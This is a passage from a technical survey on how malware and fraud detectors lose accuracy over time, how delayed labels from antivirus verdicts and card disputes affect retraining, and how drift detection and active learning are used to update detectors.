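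It would be a mistake to set these F1 scores beside TESSERACT's, because Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. They wanted the detectors to train on a wide range of malware. The effect on F1 can be calculated by keeping the error rates in the table fixed and changing only the share of malware:

| Error rates from | F1 if half the apps are malware | F1 if 10% are malware |
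|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Balanced classes raise the first score by ten points but the last by only three, so the decline looks steeper than it would with a realistic mix. Balancing the training data also changes the detector's errors. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training set from 10% to 55%, Drebin missed 10,409 malicious apps instead of 13,251, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053.

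LAMDA is heavily unbalanced in its last few years. It has 7,892 malicious apps from 2023, 794 from 2024 and only 23 from 2025, compared with 44,640 harmless apps from 2025, because the archive held few recent apps that four antivirus products had flagged. A detector with a false positive rate of 1.3% would wrongly flag about 580 of the harmless apps from 2025, so its F1 for that year would be only 0.07 even if it caught all 23 malicious ones.

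Much of the apparent drift between 2023 and 2024, which Haque and colleagues infer from a fall in F1, could be due to a shortage of labelled malware. F1 would still have fallen from 0.50 in 2023 to 0.34 in 2024 and 0.03 in 2025 if the detector's error rates had stayed at their 2018–2025 averages.

The miss rate is better for comparing the two studies because it doesn't depend on the number of harmless apps. Their results roughly agree on this measure. Drebin missed 51% of malware in an average month of its first two test years and 61% over all four, while LightGBM on LAMDA missed 50.5% in 2016–2017 and 64.1% after that. The methods and years differ, so the match is partly luck.

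The long-run results were different when Haque and colleagues ran LightGBM on API Graph, an older Android dataset, training on apps from 2012. F1 fell from 86.0 in 2013 to 66.8 in 2014 and then stayed at about that level, averaging 68.2 over 2015–2018. It seems a detector can lose much of its accuracy in the first couple of years and then lose little more.

### Recent results on Windows

In studies from 2025 and 2026, Windows malware detectors lost anywhere from almost none to nearly half of their starting score, depending largely on how much time separated the training files from the test files. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) tested the shortest gap, using *EMBER2024*, a successor to the EMBER dataset with 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs. They trained a LightGBM detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. It caught 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate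 of 1%, and they concluded that their features hold up well against a few weeks of drift.

*AsmRAG* (2026) covers files from June 2023 to December 2024. A detector using EMBER's features scored an F1 of 0.948 on files from the first period, June to September 2023, and 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905 in the next three. The paper's own system, which uses a language model and retrieves known code with similar behavior, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. A language model's training text may include reports about malware from the test period, so researchers would also have to check the dates of that text to meet TESSERACT's first constraint.

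Ponte and colleagues tested the longest gap, training 30 detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and testing them on 125,921 files dated from January 2019 to April 2022. The best, which applied decision trees to EMBER's features, fell from an F1 of 0.99 to a weighted F1 of 0.78. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, started at the same score but fell to 0.52. Ponte and colleagues suggest that detectors stay accurate longer when they rely on parts of a program that change less, such as its headers.

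The performance of the six detectors that aged best went up and down from one four-month period to the next rather than declining steadily. Some periods had few files, and some of the dates may be wrong because the researchers relied on the timestamp a program receives when it is built, which malware authors can falsify. VirusTotal's records were no better, since only a third of the files appeared there and many had arrived after the dataset's creators collected them. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* had a similar problem with EMBER2024 and excluded about 10% of its files because their timestamps were inconsistent with the dates of first submission.

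The drop from 0.99 also combines the effect of ageing with the effects of two changes in the test. The starting score came from a random split of the older data, and the later files came from a different collection. A detector can do worse on another organisation's files even if they are no newer than the files it was trained on.

Training a detector on newer data doesn't seem to slow its loss of accuracy. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors of the web domain names that some malware generates automatically. Detectors trained on names from 2017 missed many names from later years. Detectors trained on 2023 data began with low error rates but got worse quickly over the next year or two.

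### Evasion and other causes of decay

A detector's decay curve can look the same whether or not attackers are trying to evade it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the files in malware family A and 10% of those in family B, and at first all malware belongs to A. If B grows to half of all malware, the catch rate falls to 50%, though B may come from a new gang that never thought about detectors. The catch rate would also fall to 50% if A's developers evaded the detector by disguising half of their files well enough that it caught only 10% of those.

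As with the SpamDam results on text-message spam, changes in harmless software cannot explain why a frozen detector misses more malware. They could still cause more false alarms, and may have done so for Drebin in 2017 and 2018, but on LAMDA the false positive rate fell. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families* summarises work by Chow and colleagues (2023), who compared an old Android detector with others trained on later data and found that harmless apps contributed very little to drift.

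Wrong labels don't explain much of the decline on LAMDA either. Haque and colleagues repeated the test using only the malware that exactly four antivirus products had flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to thirteen. LightGBM's F1 for 2016–2017 was between 0.16 and 0.25 every time, so the poor results were not confined to borderline cases. The researchers also checked for changed verdicts and found that 5.2% of the malware from 2017 now counted as harmless. This was the highest share for any year, but far too low to explain why the detector seems to have missed about 80% of that year's malware.

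That leaves changes in the malware itself, and much of this change seems to come from new families replacing old ones. Of the 1,380 families in LAMDA, only ten appear in every year the dataset covers up to 2024. Most of those ten kept fairly stable features, but three, umpay, fakeapp and dnotua, changed sharply, especially around 2017–2018. An older study by Singh and colleagues (2012) found no significant drift within the few families it followed. They also noted that malware can change for reasons other than evasion, for example when its developers switch to a newer compiler or library.

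New families explain only part of the loss of accuracy. Malicious apps that LAMDA's labelling tool could not group with any others rose from 13% of the malware in 2016 to 42% in 2017, which fits that year's collapse in accuracy. But they reached 84% in 2021, when the detectors were doing better than in 2018. Turnover can also be a form of evasion, if a gang abandons a family because antivirus products have become good at catching it, but nobody can tell this from the files alone.

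EMBER2024 comes closest to separating evasion from age. Joyce and colleagues set aside 2,709 files from 75 families that appeared only in the test period. They also collected a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five flagged when the files were rescanned 30 or more days later. They scored the detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is close to 1 if the detector can catch nearly all the malware with few false alarms.

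| Malware in the test | Share of test files | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the 12 test weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.572 |

This score, like F1, falls when malware is rare, so the lower result for new families may be largely due to their small share of the test. The challenge set makes up a larger share than the new families but scores far worse, so rarity doesn't explain the difference between them. Its files also come from all 64 weeks, including the year of training data, so their age cannot be the main reason the detector performs poorly on them. Malware that evades today's products can also evade a detector trained on data from the same months. Some of these files may have escaped notice because they were obscure, not because they were designed to evade detection.

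Even if evasion caused all the decay, the curves would not show how long attackers take to respond. Malware authors in 2017 had no reason to evade a copy of Drebin trained on apps from 2014. They were trying to evade commercial products that kept changing, and the old detector's failures are the accumulated side effects of those attempts. A curve could also stay flat while attackers changed their malware very quickly. Dorkbot's operators replaced almost all their files every week, but a detector that recognised what the files had in common would have lost no accuracy. Conversely, a single large new family could halve a detector's score after years in which no attacker had adapted.

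To know exactly when an evasive change took place, researchers have had to make the change themselves. Jurečková and Jureček (2026) used a program that generates disguised malware so they could check whether their method detected the drift at the right moment. Such tests don't show how quickly real attackers adapt.

The curves are more directly useful for deciding how often to update a detector. Drebin lost little in its first nine months, but by the fifth quarter its score had dropped by a third, so a team that retrained it once a year would have used a noticeably weaker detector for part of that time. Kan and colleagues found that retraining every month on all the new apps raised Drebin's 48-month AUT from 0.50 to 0.79. This required correct labels for 201,490 apps.

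## How long defenders wait to learn what was an attack

Outside experiments like the Drebin test, a detector has to wait for its labels. Verification latency is the time between an event, such as a payment, and the arrival of a reliable label for it. In *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) call the latency null if the label arrives at once, intermediate if it arrives after a finite delay, and extreme if it never arrives. They note that most research on choosing which examples to label assumes null latency.

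A late label can also be out of date by the time it arrives. If shops start sending cash-back offers while a spam filter's labels are delayed, those labels will reflect how well the word "cash" indicated spam before the offers began.

### From purchase to label

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a payment company checks a card payment and eventually labels it. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a phone online. Within milliseconds, the card issuer's server checks the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is blocked. Simple rules then reject payments that are very likely fraudulent, such as those to an unsecured website. The phone purchase passes, so the company authorises it.

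Software next compares the purchase with the cardholder's habits, such as how much they usually spend and where. A second set of rules and a trained classifier each score the purchase for risk, and the riskiest payments become alerts. If the phone purchase is one of them, an investigator calls the cardholder, learns that the payment was fraudulent and blocks the card. The investigator also checks the card's other recent payments, so one call can produce several labels. The company usually retrains the classifier at the end of the day.

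If the purchase does not raise an alert, the company learns of the fraud only when the cardholder notices it and disputes the payment. The delay depends on how often the cardholder checks their statements and how long the paperwork takes. If nobody complains within a set period, the company assumes the payment was genuine and adds it to the training data.

| Source of the label | Typical wait | Payments covered |
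|---|---|---|
| Investigator's call | minutes to several days | a small number of the riskiest |
| Customer's dispute | days to weeks | frauds that customers notice |
| No complaint | a fixed period, such as a week or a month | all the rest |

A fraud can get its label within minutes, but most genuine payments get theirs only when the waiting period ends. A shorter waiting period gives the detector more recent data, but more undiscovered frauds get labeled as genuine, which trains the detector to let similar payments through.

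### Payments that never get a reliable label

Investigators can check only a tiny share of payments. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) worked with the payment company Worldline and limited investigators to 100 alerts a day because of costs and how the work was organised. One set of European card data from 2013 averaged about 160,000 payments a day, 304 of them fraudulent. At 100 alerts a day, investigators would find only a third of these frauds even if every alert were correct.

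The investigators' labels are also a biased sample, since they cover only payments that the current detector scores as risky. If a new kind of fraud gets low scores, it produces no alerts or quick labels, and the detector keeps giving it low scores until customers complain.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct the bias with importance weighting, a standard method that gives less weight to the kinds of payment that investigators were especially likely to check. This made the alerts less precise, because those payments were also the most likely to be fraudulent and were therefore the most useful examples.

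This system also never labels payments that its rules reject, because only authorised payments enter the database from which the classifier learns. If a rule stops one type of fraud completely, that type disappears from the new training data. Investigators sometimes remove a rule because it causes too many false alarms, and by then a classifier that trains only on recent weeks may have no examples of the fraud that the rule used to stop.

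### How long compromised cards stay open

In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long a company using a real fraud detection system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. The company blocked only about 1% of compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. The payments in the dataset date from January to April 2017.

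The delay includes both the time before anyone suspects fraud and the wait for a label. It may still be an underestimate, because the figures cannot include cards whose owners never notice the fraud.

Thieves often use a card several times in quick succession. On about 70% of the compromised cards, at least three more payments followed within a day of the first fraud, though the owner may have made some of them. About 70% of the compromised cards were still open after a day. These two groups must overlap, so at least about 40% of the compromised cards had three or more further payments and were still open.

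Nguyen and colleagues used the wait to give a detector payments made after the one being judged. They compared two neural networks, each given five payments. One was given the payment in question and the four before it, and the other was given that payment, the two before it and the two after. The network with later payments scored 0.381 and the other 0.336, on a measure where a perfect detector scores 1. This can help investigators decide which cards to check first, but the detector cannot stop the first fraud because it has to wait for the later payments.

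### A fraud that lasts a week

Suppose a company retrains its detector every night, using only payments that are at least ten days old so that their labels have time to settle. On day 1, a gang begins a new kind of fraud, making 100 fraudulent payments a day through day 7. The payments from day 1 become old enough to use on day 11, the company retrains that night, and the new detector starts work on day 12. By then the last fraudulent payment is five days old, and the detector has stopped none of the 700.

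Retraining every hour would not help, because the labels would still be ten days old. The table shows the effect of shorter delays, assuming one day of labelled examples is enough for the detector to catch every later payment of this kind.

| Label delay | New detector starts work | Fraudulent payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | day 12 | 0 of 700 |
| 6 days | day 8 | 0 of 700 |
| 3 days | day 5 | 300 of 700 |
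| 1 day | day 3 | 500 of 700 |
| same day | day 2 | 600 of 700 |

Cutting the delay from ten days to six makes no difference to this fraud, but a further cut to three days saves 300 payments. The late labels could still be useful if the gang came back, as some phishing senders did after five or six weeks. But a detector that trains only on the most recent two weeks of labelled payments would have dropped those examples by then.

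The delay in this example is the wait for the complete set of labels, but some frauds are confirmed much sooner. If the gang's cards were blocked as quickly as those that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the company would know about roughly 30 of the first 100 within a day. It could start learning from these cases immediately, but they would be a small and biased sample.

### Combining fast and slow labels

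Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, proposed training two models. The feedback model learns only from investigators' recent verdicts, and the delayed model learns only from older payments whose labels have settled. The system averages their estimates of the probability that a payment *x* is fraudulent:

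$$P(\text{fraud} \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{feedback}}(\text{fraud} \mid x) + P_{\text{delayed}}(\text{fraud} \mid x)}{2}$$

If the feedback model gives a payment a probability of 0.9 and the delayed model gives it 0.3, the combined score is 0.6. Only 100 of about 160,000 daily payments become alerts, so in practice a payment needs a high score from both models.

Training two models lets the investigators' verdicts count for half of the final score. In these experiments, the system had 700 verdicts from the past week and about 2.5 million older labels from 16 days of payments, so the verdicts would have had little influence on a single model trained on all the labels.

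The experiments used real payments but simulated the labelling. Each day, the system received the true labels for its 100 alerts immediately and all other labels after seven days. The table gives the average number of real frauds per 100 alerts.

| Training data | 2013 payments | 2014 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 54 | 55 |
| All labels in one model | 56 | 56 |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 61 | 60 |
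| Two models, averaged | 70 | 66 |

The researchers also created sudden changes by joining months from different parts of the year. In the test with the sharpest drop, which joined October 2013 to September 2014, the single model fell from 76 correct alerts per 100 to 39, while the two-model system fell from 79 to 59.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2017 on more than 75 million payments, and this time they also counted how many of the 100 cards checked each day were compromised. On data from 2014 and 2015, the two-model system found 37, while a single model trained on all the labels found 25.

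They also tested an ideal model that received the correct label for every payment from the previous seven days, which no real company could have. It found 30 compromised cards a day. A similar model whose labels were a week older found 25, so the delay meant missing about five cards a day. The two-model system did better than the ideal model because its feedback half specialised in the riskiest payments, which are the only ones that matter for choosing alerts. The ideal model was better at ranking all payments by risk.

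When the researchers lengthened the delay to fifteen days, a model retrained daily on delayed labels found 24 compromised cards per 100, and a model never retrained found 23. Daily retraining barely helped with labels that old, although the gap was wider on the 2013 data, at 24 to 20. The two-model system found 38 with the longer delay, but it also had twice as many days of investigators' verdicts to learn from, so the result does not show that the delay was harmless.

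The results probably overstate what a company would gain in practice, because the simulated investigators always finished their 100 checks on the same day and never made a mistake.

### Antivirus verdicts that change

Researchers and security companies often take their malware labels from antivirus products, because there is no cardholder to report a mistake. These products also need time to recognise new malware. A study by Botacin and colleagues, summarised by Ceschin and colleagues, followed antivirus verdicts on two collections of malware for 30 days. The products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats, and labels could take 20 to 30 days to settle.

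*Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) cites more favourable figures from a report by the security company Damballa, in which 66% of malware was detected within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. The studies used different samples and may have counted detection differently, so the gap between their figures does not show that antivirus products became slower. Both found that a substantial share of malware went undetected for more than a week.

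When early verdicts are wrong, they usually miss malware. Miller and colleagues studied files that VirusTotal had scanned more than once. Between the first and last scans, the number of products calling the file malicious rose by at least five for 29.6% of the files and fell by at least five for only 0.25%. A detector trained on early verdicts therefore learns to treat some new malware as harmless, much as a fraud detector learns to treat undisputed fraud as legitimate.

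Ceschin and colleagues simulated delayed labels for an Android malware detector that updated itself continuously. They tested it with and without a drift detector, a program that looks for signs of change and makes the model discard old data. With immediate labels, adding the drift detector improved the results considerably. When labels arrived just one day late, the malware detector did better overall without the drift detector, and its precision with the drift detector fell by half. They explain that when the drift detector reacted to a change, the labels available for rebuilding the model were already out of date.

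The drop after one day may be so large partly because immediate labels favour the detector. They let it learn from one member of a malware family just before it classifies another, which would rarely happen in real use.

### Labels from the future

Researchers can easily hide this delay by accident. They usually collect old files, look up the latest antivirus verdicts and use these as labels for both training and testing. The training files may all be older than the test files, as TESSERACT's first constraint requires, but the training labels can still contain information that nobody had at the time.

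Miller and colleagues measured the effect on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. They retrained a detector every week and tested it on the following week's files. For the final labels, they had doubtful files rescanned in early 2015, at least eight months after they first appeared, and counted a file as malicious if at least four of 32 products flagged it.

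The detector, retrained every week with only the labels available at the time, caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Training it on the final labels, which were not yet available, inflated its measured detection rate to 91%. Also shuffling the files out of time order, as in ordinary cross-validation, added only about one more percentage point.

They also tested delays in between, this time at a false positive rate of 1%.

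| Labels used for training | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| Verdicts available at the time | 76% |
| Final labels, four weeks after a file appears | 80% |
| Final labels, one week after a file appears | 84% |
| Final labels, immediately | 92% |

Reducing the delay from four weeks to one gained four points, and eliminating it gained another eight. The figures for one and four weeks are upper limits, since antivirus products can take longer than that to recognise some malware. These results also suggest caution about tests of frequent retraining, such as Kan and colleagues', because a company that retrained monthly would still have wrong labels for some of its newest files.

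### Expert reviews and provisional labels

Companies can get some labels sooner by paying experts to examine files. In the same study, Miller and colleagues simulated a reviewer who correctly labeled a limited number of files that the antivirus products had not flagged. With an average of ten reviews a day, the detector caught 77% of malware instead of 72%, again at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With 80 a day it caught 89%, close to the 91% it reached with final labels for everything. The average gain per daily review fell from half a percentage point over the first ten to less than a fifth of a point over the next seventy.

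Real reviewers would do worse than the simulated one, because it gave the detector the antivirus industry's final label months early. When Miller and colleagues made the simulated reviewer miss 10% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of harmless files, the detection rate with 80 reviews fell from 89% to 82%.

The number of reviews needed at full scale is also uncertain. The dataset averaged about 1,200 different files a day, so 80 daily reviews covered roughly one in fifteen. The security company McAfee was receiving more than 300,000 files a day at the time, and covering the same proportion would have taken about 20,000 reviews a day. Miller and colleagues point out that a company could train on a sample of its files, which would require fewer reviews.

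The detector also caught malware that every antivirus product had missed at first. With 80 reviews a day and the 1% false positive setting, it caught about 3,000 (44%) of the 6,873 such files. At that setting it also flagged about 1,200 (2%) of the 61,213 harmless files that no product had flagged at first.

More recent work still treats labels as a bottleneck. *SEED* (2026) presents a malware detector for teams that can obtain few labels. It lists changing verdicts, limited budgets and the lack of checks on labelling methods among the field's problems. *ADAPT* attributes long delays to the resources labelling requires and avoids the wait by using the detector's own predictions as provisional labels.

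Provisional labels are available immediately, but they can reinforce the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses a new malware family, it labels those files harmless and then trains on them. Ceschin and colleagues warn that this also exposes a detector to poisoning, in which attackers corrupt it through its training data. The mathematical guarantees that *ADAPT* cites for this kind of training assume the data change gradually, so they may not hold when an entirely new family appears.

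## Noticing change and retraining the detector

Even when labels arrive, a company has to decide when to retrain its detector, which new items to pay experts to label, and how much old data to keep. Most experiments on these decisions use malware.

### How drift detectors work

Drift detectors look for signs that a trained detector has gone out of date. The most direct kind counts errors. If a malware detector normally misses 10 of every 100 malicious files and has missed 25 of the last 100, something has probably changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* notes that researchers consider this approach more reliable than the alternatives because it focuses on cases where the detector does badly. But counting errors requires labels, which can take weeks to get for malware, and it leaves out items that nobody labels, such as new frauds with low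 risk scores.

Other drift detectors compare new inputs with old ones and need no labels. One method is a statistical test of whether two batches of files could have come from the same distribution. Another uses a one-class support vector machine to draw a boundary around most of the files in one batch, then counts how many files in the next batch fall outside it. If 5 of the first 50 files are outside and 20 of the next 50 are, the ratio of files outside to files inside rises from 0.11 to 0.67. The detector reports drift if the ratio changes by more than a set threshold.

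A third method sorts two neighbouring batches into groups of similar files and measures how well separated the groups are. For each file, *a* is the average distance to the other files in its group, and *b* is the average distance to the files in the nearest other group. The file's silhouette coefficient is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A file with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 scores 0.75. The program averages this score over all the files and reports drift if the average changes by more than, say, 0.05 from one pair of batches to the next.

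Methods that monitor only inputs cannot detect when an input's meaning changes, as when the word "cash" is as common as ever but now comes mostly from honest shops. They can also raise false alarms, as they might when a new compiler alters thousands of programs without making any of them harder to classify.

Some drift detectors instead check how well past data support the model's classifications. Transcend, for example, compares each new file with past files in the class the model assigned it. If the model labels a file malicious, but only 2 of 100 known malicious files fit that class worse, the new file is probably unlike anything in the training data. This check works less well for an attack that closely resembles ordinary software, because the model can confidently label it harmless.

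Signals that need no labels seem only loosely related to the loss of accuracy. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* tested several on the six largest Windows malware families in EMBER2024. Most measured how much a model's rules changed when the researchers retrained it on the next two months of files. For models that distinguish one malware family from another, the best signal had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy in the following period. For models that distinguish malware from harmless files, the strongest average was only −0.22, and the same signal had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. These correlations are rough because they rest on a handful of two-month periods, but they differ so much between families that a company could not safely use one threshold for all of them.

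### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

A company can retrain its detector at fixed intervals or wait until a drift detector raises an alarm. A fixed schedule wastes effort when little is changing and can be too slow during rapid change. In tests on EMBER2024, retraining every two months kept accuracy at about 98% for four of the families, but accuracy for a fifth, wacatac, fell to 60% in the middle of the year.

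Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, compared retraining at every step with retraining only when drift was detected, using 23,380 Android malware samples from five families. They put each family's samples in date order, divided them into batches of 50, and trained models to tell that family from another. Retraining at every step required 423 models. Retraining only when the average silhouette coefficient changed by more than 0.05 required 256, or 39.5% fewer, and reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average. The reduction in models ranged from 31% for the family with the highest share of batches flagged for drift to 49% for the family with the lowest.

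*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining* extended this comparison in 2026 to three drift detectors and all 20 pairings of the same five families. The table gives the results for a neural network, with each drift detector at a medium setting.

| When the researchers retrained | Average accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| At every batch | 96.7% | none |
| After a clustering alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
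| After a one-class alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| After a statistical-test alarm | 93.8% | 69% |

Waiting for the one-class alarm lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the error rate rose by about half, from 3.3% to 5.1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work retraining takes. These models were small, each trained on a few dozen files, so retraining took little computing. A real company might save more effort on labeling, if its experts had to examine new files only after an alarm.

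The results may not carry over to a working detector. The two studies used the same dataset and share an author, so the second is not an independent check of the first. Neither included harmless apps. Both trained each new model on the first part of a batch and tested it on the rest of that batch. This leaves out the wait for labels and most of the change that would happen during that wait. The 2026 study also tuned its models on the test data, which it describes as giving an upper bound on performance.

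The dates are also doubtful, because all five families in Mishra and Stamp's data begin on 29 February 2008, months before the first Android phone went on sale. The model that was never retrained learned from the first batch, so it may not have learned from the oldest malware.

Retraining after an alarm does not necessarily shorten a defender's adaptation lag. These drift detectors need a full batch of samples before they can compare, and at the average rate in Mishra and Stamp's data, 50 samples of the Boxer family took about seven weeks to appear. A large antivirus company would fill a batch much sooner. Smaller batches would also speed up the alarm, but the 2026 researchers found they made results noisier. After the alarm, the defender still has to get labels for the new files.

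### Choosing which files to label

Active learning is meant to get the most from a limited number of expert labels. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, sends experts the files the detector is least sure about. If the detector gives one file a 55% chance of being malicious and another a 98% chance, the first goes to the expert.

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) is the usual reference point for what retraining can achieve. It reports that, without updates, a detector trained on one year of apps fell from an F1 score of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. The paper gives 0.99 as the score to expect without drift, so the fall probably includes an immediate loss when the detector moved from familiar apps to later ones.

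They then simulated monthly updates on about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, 10% of them malicious. The detector started with the apps from 2012. Each month it chose 200 new apps for labelling, about 5% of that month's total. The researchers then updated the detector and tested it on the following month's apps.

| Method | Average share of malware missed |
|---|---|
| Detector never updated | 38% |
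| Best earlier active-learning method | 14% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 9% |

The false positive rate also fell, from 0.86% with the best earlier method to 0.48% with Chen and colleagues' method. They describe these as averages over seven years, but the test covered five and a half, because they used 2012 for training and the first half of 2013 for choosing settings.

The first of the method's two main parts is an encoder, a neural network that places each app at a point in an abstract space so that similar apps are close together. Training pulls apps from the same malware family very close together, keeps different malware families fairly close, and pushes malicious and harmless apps at least twice as far apart. An earlier system, CADE, also learned distances between apps, but it treated two malware families as no more alike than malware and harmless software. Since most apps are harmless,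 CADE tended to place new malware among them. In one demonstration, about half the apps from a new family, admogo, landed in or near the harmless region. Chen and colleagues' encoder placed them with the other malware, although it had never been trained on that family.

The second part chooses the apps for labelling. The detector guesses whether a new app *i* is malicious and finds the labelled apps nearest to it. Let *S* be the neighbours whose labels match the guess and *O* the ones whose labels do not. The app's score is

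$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\max(0,\, d_{ij}-m) \;+\; \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j \in O}\max(0,\, 2m-d_{ij}) \;-\; \lambda \log p_i$$

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two apps, *m* is a fixed margin, *p*ᵢ is the probability the detector assigns to its prediction, and *λ* sets the weight of that confidence. Experts label the apps with the highest scores.

Suppose *m* is 1 and the detector predicts that an app is harmless. Its harmless neighbours are at distances of 1.2 and 1.4, and its malicious neighbours are at 0.8 and 1.0. The first term is 0.3 and the second is 1.1, which gives a high score of 1.4 before counting the detector's own uncertainty. If all the app's neighbours were close and matched the prediction, both terms would be zero. This is usually the case for a slightly altered member of a known family, so the experts don't need to spend time on it.

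Chen and colleagues also continued training the existing model each month, whereas earlier studies had retrained from scratch. This made the model learn more from the few new examples. For an ordinary neural network using uncertainty sampling, continued training reduced the share of malware missed from 19.7% to 15.9%. A version of CADE upgraded with this and several other changes missed 11.8%. A good part of the improvement from 14% to 9% may therefore come from better engineering rather than the new way of choosing apps.

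The choice of which apps to label affected the detector's recovery in one episode. In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware that the detectors missed. Chen and colleagues' detector and the best earlier one both misclassified every Mecor app that month, and their F1 scores fell to 0.83 and 0.79, respectively. Chen and colleagues' method selected some Mecor apps for labelling in June, and its F1 was back at 0.94 in July. The earlier method, which selected the apps with the least certain classifications, never selected a Mecor app, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

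The new method's lag of about a month was as short as the experiment allowed, since the researchers updated the model monthly. They also assumed that experts would label every chosen app immediately and correctly, and used later antivirus verdicts as those labels. A real company would have needed experts who could recognise Mecor in June without the later verdicts.

The results were much worse on apps from 2019 to 2021. The table shows the share of malware missed by the new method and by uncertainty sampling with a support vector machine, a simple classifier that was usually the strongest earlier option.

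| Labels a month | Older apps, new method | Older apps, earlier method | Newer apps, new method | Newer apps, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 16.9% | 27.7% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 15.4% | 27.4% | 43.1% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 27.7% | 40.3% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 12.9% | 21.5% | 34.7% |

On the newer apps, the method had a bigger lead, but with 200 labels a month it still missed more than a quarter of the malware, at least as much as with 50. The newer test should have been fairly easy in one respect, because it counted an app as malicious only if more than 15 antivirus products had flagged it.

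### What later studies found

In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) reran the published code and got nearly the same results. They then looked for test apps with features identical to those of a training app. A detector can classify such an app correctly by memorizing the training app's label. Depending on the month and the number of labels, these apps made up about 10–40% of the older test data and 10–30% of the newer data. The table shows the share of malware missed with 200 labels a month, before and after Liu and colleagues removed these apps.

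| Test apps | Chen and colleagues' method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Older, all | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| Older, without matches | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Newer, all | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| Newer, without matches | 43.2% | 48.9% |

The newer method stayed ahead, but on the newer apps its lead fell from 11 points to 6. With 50 labels a month, the lead fell from 19 points to 2. Liu and colleagues argue that the results without matches better reflect a detector's practical value, because a company can probably catch known malware by simpler means, such as a stored signature. That may be too strict, since two different files can have the same features, and a signature might not match both. The original figures are closer to the protection users would get, but the stricter figures are a better measure of how well a detector copes with attacks that have really changed. By that measure, the method missed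 more than two fifths of recent malware.

Simpler methods may also detect their own likely errors about as well as more complex ones. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) ranked files by the confidence of DeepDrebin, the plain neural network that Kan and colleagues tested. In some settings, this ranking matched or beat both CADE and a hierarchical contrastive method like the one Chen and colleagues introduced. Good overall accuracy did not guarantee that a detector would keep identifying the riskiest files over a long deployment.

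CADE did badly on data covering a longer period. Haque and colleagues tested it on the older Android dataset and on LAMDA, their collection of apps from 2013 to 2025. Its F1 fell from 0.89 on the older dataset to 0.44 on LAMDA, the share of malware it missed rose from 12% to 47%, and its false positive rate rose from 1% to 17%. The LightGBM detector that they never updated averaged an F1 of 0.47 on LAMDA's apps from 2018 onwards. CADE's updates therefore do not appear to have helped much, though the two LAMDA tests may not cover the same months.

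Researchers disagree about whether updating the model is enough or its features need updating too. Chen and colleagues used the same list of features throughout and cite work that found adding new ones did little to reduce drift. But *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families* describes a 2023 study by Ceschin and colleagues that updated both the classifier and its choice of features whenever drift reached a certain level. This improved F1 by 22% on one Android dataset and 9% on another, compared with retraining the classifier alone. *HYDRA* (2026) instead looks for features that drift less, by analysing a program's structure at several levels. It cites research by Li and colleagues showing that neither retraining from scratch nor adjusting an existing model is enough when labels are scarce.

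### Forgetting old attacks

A neural network can lose its ability to recognise old attacks as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, and training on new malware adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the new files. If the old files are no longer in the training data, training won't correct any errors these changes cause on them.

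This matters because attackers reuse old material. Mishra and Stamp noticed that a model they never retrained sometimes regained accuracy, and they suggest that older variants had come back into circulation. A detector that had forgotten those variants would have to relearn them, with the same wait for labels as the first time.

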